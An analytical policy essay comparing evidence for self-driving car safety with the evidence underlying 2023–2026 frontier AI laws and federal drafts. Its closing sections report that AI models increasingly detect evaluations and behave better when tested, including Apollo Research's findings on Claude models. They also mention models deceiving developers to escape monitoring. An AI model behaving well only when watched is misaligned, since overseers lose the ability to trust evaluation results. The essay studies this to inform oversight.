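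Montana Legislature's *Committee Topic* lists an analysis of California traffic deaths among the material the committee received in July 2024. Kaitlyn Harger, an economist at the Chamber of Progress, wrote it. Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) names Google and Waymo among the companies that paid for this lobby group at its founding, though they have no vote on its policies. Harger, in *AVs in California Could Have Saved Up to 1,300 Lives*, reached her headline figure in four steps:

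1. She read California's accident reports on autonomous vehicles for 2020 to 2022 and found no deaths and three serious injuries.
2. She took Waymo's own estimate that its cars were 85 percent less likely than human drivers to be in a crash that injured someone.
3. She applied the same 85 percent to deaths.
4. She assumed that autonomous vehicles would replace 1.3, 3.2 or 13 percent of cars.

By her figures, California had roughly 12,150 road deaths in those three years. Reducing 13 percent of those deaths by 85 percent would save about 1,340 lives. The arithmetic is correct, but no evidence supports the third step, and she does not say how many miles were driven without a death.

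Chamber of Progress soon repeated the figure without the 13 percent condition, writing in *Sen. Cortese shelves SB 915 following vocal opposition* that autonomous vehicles could prevent over 1,300 deaths in three years if California allowed them statewide. The group was opposing a bill to let cities restrict the cars. The sponsor withdrew the bill, but others had also objected to it, so the figure's effect is unclear. Montana legalised the cars in 2025 under a bill that the committee had requested. The bill's preamble, quoted in the Daily Montanan's *Montana lawmakers take a closer look at autonomous vehicles* (2025), refers to finding the safest ways to promote the technology but does not call it safe.

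### What zero deaths can show

Suppose a type of car causes an average of *r* deaths per mile. The chance that it drives *N* miles without a death is e^(−*rN*). This chance falls to 5 percent when *rN* is about 3, so after *N* miles with no deaths, the highest plausible rate at 95 percent confidence is about 3/*N*.

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that its self-driving cars are at least as safe, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

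| Miles without a death | Highest plausible rate, per 100 million miles | Compared with human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300,000, about the scale of Google's testing in 2012 | 1,000 | About 900 times as high |
| 7.1 million, the basis of Waymo's 85 percent | 42 | 39 times as high |
| 50 million, Waymo's driverless total to the end of 2024 | 6 | 5.5 times as high |
| 275 million | 1.09 | The same |
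| 1.8 billion | 0.16 | 85 percent lower |

A company would need to drive 1.8 billion miles without a death to support Harger's assumption. Waymo drove only about 70,000 miles without a driver in California between 2020 and 2022.

At the national rate, human drivers would also have had a better than even chance of covering 50 million miles without a death, so having no deaths over that distance is not enough to distinguish a good driver from an average one. This does not mean the cars were dangerous.

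The benchmark also depends on which roads are counted. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counts 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on city roads other than freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to about 136 million miles. Waymo had passed 96 million miles by June 2025, according to *The Case For, and Future of, Autonomous Vehicles* (Singleton, 2025), a Chamber of Progress presentation to New Mexico legislators.

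Ordinary crashes are much more common than deaths, so comparing crash rates can show sooner whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Human drivers on the same roads have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, or 1.2 per 300,000 miles, the distance Google's cars had driven by 2012. An average driver would have had a 30 percent chance of driving that far without a police-reported crash, so even a perfect record for Google's cars would have been unremarkable.

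### The Standing General Order

NHTSA's Standing General Order of June 2021 was the first national requirement to report crashes involving driving automation. It covers cars with Level 2 or higher automation if the system was running within 30 seconds of the crash. For Level 4 cars, companies at first had to report any physical contact. Since June 2025, the damage threshold for reporting has been closer to the one police use for ordinary drivers.

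In 2017 the NTSB asked for data on both crashes and miles driven, but NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order collects only crash reports. NHTSA wanted early warning of defects, which a cluster of similar reports can provide without mileage data. It opened its second Autopilot investigation on the basis of eleven crashes at emergency scenes.

Calculating a crash rate requires knowing how many miles the cars drove. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo cars without drivers had 64 crashes that Teoh and his colleagues thought a reasonable person would have reported to the police, while cars from its rival Cruise had 41. Waymo publishes its mileage, so the researchers could calculate its rate, which was 1.28 such crashes per million miles. They could not calculate a rate for Cruise, which did not publish comparable figures.

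Companies also often filed several reports for the same crash, so the 1,692 records described 977 incidents. Nearly all the descriptions had some text blacked out, and a few were blank. In a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators quote NHTSA's warning that it has not adjusted the counts "by any measure of exposure".

### Cruise: 75 days from expansion to suspension

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran robotaxis in San Francisco. On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, let Cruise and Waymo charge fares throughout the city at any hour. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) had urged approval, citing competitiveness and jobs for people who cannot drive, while city fire and transit officials had objected. Eight days after the vote, the Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses the cars, asked Cruise to halve its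 fleet because one of its cars had collided with a fire engine.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then pulled towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Officials complained that Cruise had not shown them the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports a settlement of roughly $10 million with the victim and a fine from California regulators. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

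The 2012 law that declared the cars safe also allowed the DMV to act quickly. Its operative sections let the department write rules for the "revocation, suspension, or denial" of any approval, and they require a manufacturer to satisfy officials that its cars are safe before the public can use them. Cruise still had the burden of proof, and it could not use the law's opening declaration against the suspension.

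Reversing the decision also caused little practical disruption. Cruise owned all its cars, fewer than a thousand, and could take them off the road overnight. Nobody had bought one or relied on one to commute. Arizona reversed itself just as fast in 2018, when its governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after one of the company's cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Arizona had no comparable statute and had relied on an executive order. Both cases seem to fit Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct.

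Officials reacted to a single terrible Cruise crash, part of which was on video. Nobody outside Cruise knew its crash rate, so a company whose cars drove moderately worse than humans might have kept its permit for years if none of them had a dramatic failure.

### Independent checks on Waymo

Waymo had said for some time that its cars crashed less than people do. Teoh and his colleagues tested this with crashes reported under the Standing General Order from July 2021 to December 2024:

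1. They removed duplicates, then incidents on private property, incidents that were not really crashes, and those where a person was driving. This left 736 crashes involving all companies.
2. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Companies report scrapes that human drivers never mention, so a raw comparison would be unfair to the machines.
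3. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted every "maybe" as a yes. About 22 percent of the crashes qualified.
4. They compared Waymo's driverless crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin areas, leaving out freeways, which Waymo did not then use without a driver.

| Per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
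| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68 percent lower |
| Crashes with injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81 percent lower |
| Running into the back of another vehicle | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91 percent lower |
| Crashes with cyclists | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19 percent higher, from three crashes |

The 95 percent confidence interval for Waymo's overall crash rate runs from 60 to 75 percent lower. The difference varied by city, from 76 percent lower in Phoenix to 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher, but that figure was based on two crashes.

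Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash descriptions, so this evidence is only partly independent. The result is still hard to dismiss. Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than threefold to hide a crash rate equal to human drivers'. The evidence is weaker where it relies on the researchers' judgments about what a reasonable person would report, because they counted only 64 of the 372 reported incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars. They would have had to count about 203 for Waymo to match human drivers. Across all companies, police had been involved in 16 percent of the incidents the researchers left out. If they had added that share of Waymo's excluded incidents, its crash rate would still have been about 44 percent lower than human drivers'.

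The injury figure needs more caution, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. Having nobody inside to hurt is a real benefit, but it is not evidence of better driving. The researchers also could not match streets, hours or weather. The San Francisco benchmark covers Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. City streets may well be harder to drive on, and if so, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage there.

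In this case, outside evidence broadly supported Waymo's claim. Waymo estimated 85 percent fewer injury crashes, the figure Harger used, and the institute estimated 81 percent. Step 2 of her analysis therefore holds up reasonably well, but her inference from injuries to deaths is still unsupported.

Teoh and his colleagues warn that their result may not apply to new cities or other companies, and that a lower crash rate than people have does not make a car "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The study ends before some of Waymo's more recent problems. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), by July 2026 Waymo had recalled thousands of cars and suspended its freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars had repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. Such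 failures can be serious and still hardly affect an average over 50 million miles.

State officials cited the result within days. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), the head of the association, which represents state highway safety offices, argued that "progress, not perfection" should be the standard for autonomous vehicles in general. But the data cover only Waymo, the one company that had published enough mileage for anyone to check.

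### Tesla's claims for its supervised system

Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver remains responsible. After the company launched a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, its chief financial officer reportedly said that a car using the system was "10x safer" than a human-driven one. Musk later used a chart to claim 85 percent fewer crashes.

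On 16 June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims. Their letter draws on a Reuters investigation and describes four faults:

- **Different crashes.** Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag went off, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category. If towed crashes were twice as common as airbag crashes, a Tesla that was exactly average would look twice as safe.
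- **Different cars.** It compared its fairly new cars with all cars on American roads, many of which are older and lack automatic braking.
- **A short window.** It counted a crash against the system only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA uses 30. A driver who takes over ten seconds before a crash, because the car is heading somewhere dangerous, would drop out of Tesla's count.
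- **Missing reports.** Tesla's figures depend on cars sending data after a crash, and a violent crash can destroy the equipment that sends it.

The senators are critics of Tesla, and their suggestion that it may have chosen the wrong comparison on purpose goes beyond the evidence. The four faults are specific and easy to check, and all of them bias the result in Tesla's favour. Nobody has shown how large their combined effect is. After correction, the system could still be safer than an unassisted driver, though a tenfold advantage looks very unlikely.

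Quality Control Systems raised the last problem in 2019 about the 40 percent Autosteer figure. This time no agency has adopted Tesla's number, so Tesla cannot present it as the government's. But NHTSA does not collect the mileage data it would need to refute the claim. The senators also complain that Tesla is the only company that regularly blacks out the details of its crash reports. They asked NHTSA to require every company to report its miles, its fleet size and the data behind any public safety claim.

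### What federal and state rules ask of the maker

A company can satisfy most current rules without showing how well its car drives.

| Rule | What the maker supplies | Evidence about driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's 2012 law | Certificates of required features, proof of road testing, $5 million in insurance or a bond | Yes, if the DMV asks for enough |
| Arizona's law | A plan for dealing with police, and compliance with registration and insurance rules | No |
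| Kentucky's 2024 law | A safety and communication plan for police, and $1 million in insurance per vehicle | No |
| Standing General Order | Crash reports | Crashes without miles |
| Federal vehicle standards | The maker's own certificate | No |

The Arizona entry comes from an Arizona State Senate bill summary, and the Kentucky entry from Route Fifty's *Self-driving cars aren’t here yet, but states are getting the rules ready* (2024). The Kentucky bill's sponsor told Route Fifty that he expected the rules to ensure that self-driving vehicles were safer than distracted human drivers. Insurance may encourage this, since insurers will charge more for cars that crash often, but the police plan cannot.

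In July 2026, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison said the agency would seek comments on the "behavioral competencies" a self-driving car should have and on tests to measure them, and that it aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He wants objective tests so that a manufacturer can know "with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. Such tests would be the first federal standard for how these cars behave. But developers can train for a fixed test, so a car that scores well may still drive badly on a flooded street or in a badly marked construction site. Regulators would still need crash rates as a check.

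The agency is also moving to remove older requirements. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the rule that driverless vehicles must have a manual brake pedal, and it is reconsidering the mirror requirement.

The main dispute in Congress is over who may regulate self-driving cars. In 2017 the House passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from setting their own performance standards for these cars, but the Senate never passed it. The version introduced in 2026 relies on a safety case written by the manufacturer, which could be strong evidence if outsiders can examine it but otherwise not much better than a certificate. The office of California state senator Cortese warns that the bill could strip states of their authority, which would include the power the DMV used against Cruise. California might then still have to rely on developers' data, but it could no longer act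 on its own doubts about them.

Supporters of a national framework still make safety their first argument. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) says self-driving cars can react faster than any human and "consistently follow traffic laws", which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's record around school buses. By July, San Francisco, which had welcomed the cars, was seeking tighter federal control. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city's mayor backed a bill by Representative Kevin Mullin on cars that obstruct emergency crews.

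Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, robotaxis with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. Under the federal system of self-certification, Tesla itself had certified that they met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), investigators will examine the technical data Tesla relied on and how far the certification depended on deciding that some standards did not apply to a car without controls. The federal standards cover equipment and crash protection, so Tesla could pass the audit without anyone measuring how well the Cybercab drives.

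## 2023 to 2026: what early AI laws declare, and on whose evidence

California's legislators declared in 2012 that companies had been testing self-driving cars safely. No American state has made a comparable declaration about frontier models, the general-purpose AI systems that developers train with the most computing power, and the presidential orders of 2023 and 2025 do not declare AI systems safe either. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models since September 2025. Legislators described benefits and risks, and required developers to publish their own plans for managing the risks. Developers' evidence therefore affects what counts as complying with these laws more than it affects what the laws declare.

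### What presidents and legislators declared

In his order of October 2023, President Biden wrote that AI had "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". The order required developers to give the government their safety test results for the largest new models, initially those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (100 trillion trillion). President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In his own order of January 2025 he called earlier AI policies "barriers to American AI innovation", and in another that December he complained of "excessive State regulation". Neither of Trump's orders claims that developers' safeguards are adequate. But removing a requirement implies that the country can do without it, and, as with grandfathered chemicals, nobody had to put evidence for that judgement on record.

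The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, was the state's first frontier AI bill. One of its four findings warns that future AI without proper human controls might create "novel threats to public safety and security". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", a worry people usually have about official statements that something is safe.

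Newsom then convened the expert group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and in September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) opens with 16 findings. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the replacement in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has ten findings. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. The version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, begins with definitions and has no findings.

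| Text | Claim of benefit | Claim of risk | Claim that existing safeguards suffice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's order, 2023 | "promise" | "peril" | None |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "a wide range of benefits for Californians" | "novel threats" | None |
| Trump's order, January 2025 | "human flourishing", competitiveness, security | "ideological bias" | None |
| SB 53, 2025 | Advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science | "catastrophic risks" | Partial: major developers follow "an industry best practice", but not all report enough |
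| Trump's order, December 2025 | American leadership in AI | "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" | None |
| RAISE Act, amended 2026 | Almost the same as SB 53 | "catastrophic risks" | Almost the same as SB 53 |
| Illinois law, 2026 | No findings | No findings | No findings |

The claims of risk are cautious. In SB 53, California's legislators wrote that "there is concern" that AI systems built without diligence could have dangerous capabilities, and named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They did not find that any existing model was dangerous. They cited the expert group's report and testimony from legislative hearings for their view of the risk, but cited no source for their claims of benefit.

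### How the wording spread

Much of this text is copied from bill to bill. The sentence about medicine and wildfire forecasting appears in the vetoed SB 1047, then in SB 53 with "generative artificial intelligence" changed to "foundation models", and then in the RAISE Act. Two other Illinois General Assembly bills reuse the sentence's opening. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* uses SB 1047's wording, and the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* uses SB 53's.

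California and New York also each declare that they are "leading the world" in AI innovation and research. The contradiction does no harm because the claim has no legal consequences, but it suggests that legislatures do little to check findings before a vote.

All ten of New York's findings have a close counterpart in SB 53. New York left out six of California's findings, including the only two that mentioned the expert report. Its legislators thus kept the conclusions without the references, much as a company can cite a recently cleared medical device without mentioning the older device that clearance relied on.

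The rules spread in the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one core template. All three use the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order and define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Copying another state's law appeals to companies because they can run one compliance programme for three states. So far, legislators have still changed some of the requirements. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and Illinois added outside audits.

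### The nearest things to a safety finding

The finding that major developers have "voluntarily established" frontier AI frameworks as a best practice is the closest any of these laws comes to approving what developers already do. A frontier AI framework is a company's written procedure for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The evidence for the finding can only have been the companies' own publications, since they wrote the frameworks. The companies had indeed published them. The finding does not address whether the frameworks work, although a reader could easily take "best practice" as an endorsement.

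But legislators added that not all developers disclose enough, and used that as the reason for making disclosure mandatory. In the leaded petrol and Autopilot cases, by contrast, officials used favourable evidence to justify doing less.

California's SB 53 also includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk "in the future". This implies that they do not pose it now, but the law gives no evidence for that. SB 53 imposes no duties for models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A developer above that threshold but with revenue of $500 million or less must report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but need not write a framework. Developers keep getting more capability from less computing power, so the threshold could quickly become outdated. Legislators anticipated this by requiring a state department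 to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

New York's register of developers might mislead people more. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January to sign up, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The statute requires registrants to provide names, addresses, owners and contacts, although officials may require more. A customer who hears that a company is "registered" under a safety act may assume that somebody tested its models, as people wrongly assumed about chemicals in the EPA's inventory.

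Supporters of the laws have made larger claims than the laws contain. The Illinois act does not require anyone to establish that AI technologies are safe, but when the governor signed it, its sponsor, Daniel Didech, said that governments build safeguards so that "everyday people can trust that these technologies are safe", according to the Daily Herald.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

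California's law works like this for a large developer:

1. The company writes a framework, which includes the thresholds at which it would consider a model potentially catastrophic.
2. It assesses each new model under that framework.
3. It publishes a summary of the results when it releases the model, or earlier. It may black out trade secrets and security details.
4. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company fails to publish, makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework.

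No official has to approve the framework or the model. A company that sets its thresholds very high can obey the law while releasing a model that a more careful rival would hold back. And because the penalty is for breaking promises, lawyers may advise the company to promise less.

There are limits on this. A company must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, and journalists, customers and competitors can compare frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules could. That is a reasonable argument for keeping technical standards out of a statute in 2025, but a less persuasive one against letting outsiders check the company's answers.

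An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, a start date meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53*. The committee had added the audits to carry out the expert group's advice on third-party assessment. The enacted law endorses the group's "sound principles" but does not require audits. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

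New York's amendments followed the same pattern. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final act omits the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have required somebody to judge the model itself. The amended act has no similar prohibition.

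| | California | New York | Illinois (as the state Senate passed it) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Officials must recommend updates | Yearly from 2027, definitions only | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2029 |

Illinois was the first state to require audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). In the Senate's version, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can forbid copying or note-taking. The developer then publishes the report with its own redactions.

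These audits would provide the first routine independent evidence under any of these laws, but only about the developer's conduct. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the act, which mostly means whether it followed its own framework. A developer with weak thresholds and good records would pass. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and in drug research the funding effect appeared even when payment did not formally depend on the result.

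### What the public cannot obtain

One finding in SB 53 does serve a legal purpose. California's constitution requires legislators to justify any new limit on public access to government records. SB 53 exempts incident reports, risk assessments and employees' reports from the state's public records law, so it ends with a finding that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety. New York and Illinois exempt similar documents.

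Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon would be dangerous to publish, but the exemption covers every incident report. Quality Control Systems got the data behind NHTSA's Autosteer figure after 641 days and a lawsuit, whereas a researcher would have no right to the incident reports behind an official California statement about AI. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary that combines the reports and removes the companies' names, so outsiders will not be able to work out an incident rate for any one developer.

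Under the definition of an incident, a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Excluding such tests has a good purpose, since developers who had to report every bad test result might run fewer tests. But the first signs of trouble will often come from tests, and the public will learn about those only if the company chooses to include them in its summary.

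Employees are the other possible source of evidence. California protects staff who work on these risks if they tell officials that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a substantial danger. These employees can report what a summary omits, but their reports are also secret.

### Lawsuits, and a bill that OpenAI backed

None of the three state laws gives a developer immunity for following its own framework. California and New York both provide that the new duties add to existing law and do not limit anyone's remedies. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives injured people no new right to sue for violations but leaves their existing rights unchanged. An AI developer is in a weaker legal position than Monsanto after *Durnell* or Medtronic after *Riegel*, because it has no federal approval to invoke against a state verdict.

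Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, includes a modest safe harbour. A company can defend itself by showing that it discovered a violation through its own testing, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognised risk framework. The law mainly covers uses such as manipulation and intentional discrimination, and contains little about catastrophic risk.

SB 3444, a bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026, went much further. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable if its model helped cause the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage, as long as it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. If a developer that had published both documents negligently skipped a test that would have revealed a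 danger, and 200 people died, their families would lose in court. Tolomia (2026) reported OpenAI's support for the bill in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*.

The bill also had its own version of substantial equivalence. A developer could skip both documents and keep the protection if it did not "reasonably foresee" a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. This was stricter than the rule for medical devices because the older model had to have been evaluated, which prevented long chains of untested models. But it was looser because the developer would have relied on its own expectation, whereas FDA compares the new device with the old one. New abilities are hard to foresee without testing.

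SB 3444 is the closest American legislators have come to treating a developer's evidence as a finding of adequate safety and giving the developer legal protection on that basis. Experts told Fortune (2026) that it set a very low bar and was unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a rival bill, and Illinois enacted a third, SB 315, with both companies' support.

### Federal drafts in 2026

Members of Congress and President Trump have each tried to override state AI laws without first replacing them with anything comparable. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Around the start of June 2026 he signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call (2026). These reviews can produce independent evidence,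 but a company that wants to hide a bad result can decline to take part.

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) lists its main provisions. Large developers would write and carry out plans for the risks of new models and report serious incidents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's small AI testing body, would get a firm legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. For three years, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

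Developers would gain most from this, since they would face one regulator and keep the part of the state laws that they write themselves. The three-year limit on the preemption is a real concession. But if Congress had passed the draft early in 2027, the preemption would have lasted until early 2030, and Illinois's audits are due to begin in 2028. If the courts counted an audit rule as a law on model development, the first two rounds of audits would probably never happen, and Congress would decide what to do next without their results.

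Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) presents the draft as a request for comment. The comments were mixed, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

Senate negotiators considered giving the government more power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report from September on talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would have required developers to design against catastrophic risks, let officials block the release of a model they judged unsafe, and let companies appeal to a federal court. It would also have overridden state AI laws. The negotiators were still arguing about who would run the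 safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted government experts involved.

How useful the blocking power is depends on who runs the tests. If developers ran them, officials would have to build a case against a model from the developer's own results and defend it in court, roughly as the EPA did with old chemicals. Government testers could at least contradict the company. The talks had stalled by 29 September, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

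Anthropic took its own draft bill to lawmakers in October. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico, describes independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, who would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department, which could ask a judge to suspend the model.

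Anthropic's draft uses the same figures as the state laws, more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, but its test is stricter, requiring a "foreseeable, imminent" risk instead of a "foreseeable and material" one. A model that made it much easier to build a biological weapon at some unknown date could meet the states' test but not the draft's. Developers would gain predictability, and protection from a sudden ban by another department under the same framework. The public would gain regular outside testing, which no federal law now requires, but states would lose some of their own rules on disclosure, incident reports and evaluation.

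Trahan, who had co-written the June draft, proposed a very different measure, the CLAIM Act, in the same month. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm. These lawsuits would directly help injured people and give outsiders a way to get documents that the state laws keep secret, just as earlier plaintiffs obtained DePuy's hip projections and Monsanto's emails.

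None of these proposals had become law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive for now after the Democrats' midterm victory, and considers a federal standard and tougher oversight possible.

### Why developers' evidence is hard to check

All these laws and most of the drafts rely on tests that developers run or commission, and several features of AI make those tests unusually hard for anyone else to verify.

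Developers replace models faster than outsiders can study them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and followed it with Opus 4.6 after 73 days. A year-long academic study would describe a model that most customers had stopped using. SB 53 requires a new report for a substantially modified model, but each developer sets out in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

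Most outsiders also see only the finished model. They can send it questions but cannot examine its parameters or training data, and often cannot see its full reasoning. Developers give a few chosen evaluators early access, usually for days or weeks. The state laws remove one obstacle to early access by not counting third-party evaluation as a release, but they do not require developers to grant it.

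Published tests become less informative over time because their questions and answers end up in the text that developers use for training. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored as much as 8 percent lower on the new problems, a sign that they had partly memorised the old ones, while the strongest models scored nearly the same on both. Tests can also become too easy. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 that the model had reached the ceiling of most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. The company therefore relied on other evidence, including a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months. Their opinions are informed, but nobody outside the company can repeat the survey.

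The hardest problem is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research, a British safety lab, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output mentioned that it might be in a test in 58 percent of scenarios, compared with 22 percent for an earlier Claude model. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to detecting tests, the model behaved worse in some experiments. Good behaviour in a test may therefore be partly due to the model detecting the test.

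As a rough calculation, suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 tests and sees no dangerous behaviour. By the rule used above for self-driving cars, the highest plausible rate is 3 in 3,000, or 0.1 percent. Now suppose the model recognised 80 percent of the tests and would have behaved well in those even if it were dangerous in ordinary use. Only the other 600 tests are informative, and the highest plausible rate rises to 0.5 percent. For a model that carries out a million tasks a day, this raises the number of dangerous acts the evaluator cannot rule out from 1,000 a day to 5,000. The evaluator cannot make this correction properly, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

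Carmakers don't have this problem, because a Waymo car does not drive better when a researcher is counting its crashes. Once people have reported the crashes, researchers can check the count against police records. Evidence from real use would help with AI too, but the developer holds the records of that use, and the state laws require reports of incidents but not of how much people used the model.

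### Outside evaluators and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic found low rates of deception and of cooperation with misuse in its own automated audit of Opus 4.6, in which other AI models play the part of users and try to provoke bad behaviour. The company concluded that the model was about as well aligned as Opus 4.5, which it considered its best-behaved frontier model until then.

Apollo Research tested the same model for the same kind of conduct but declined to make a formal assessment. Anthropic gave Apollo an early version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, then released the model on 5 February. Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo thought the results had little value without substantial new experiments, which there was no time to design. Apollo asked that nobody treat its work as evidence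 for or against the model's alignment.

Both organisations saw mostly good behaviour but disagreed about how much it proved. Anthropic had more time and could look inside the model, so its greater confidence may be justified, but it also had a product to release. To its credit, it printed Apollo's refusal in its own report. SB 53 would have required only that it state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and a shorter summary could truthfully have said that Apollo had tested the model and found nothing egregious.

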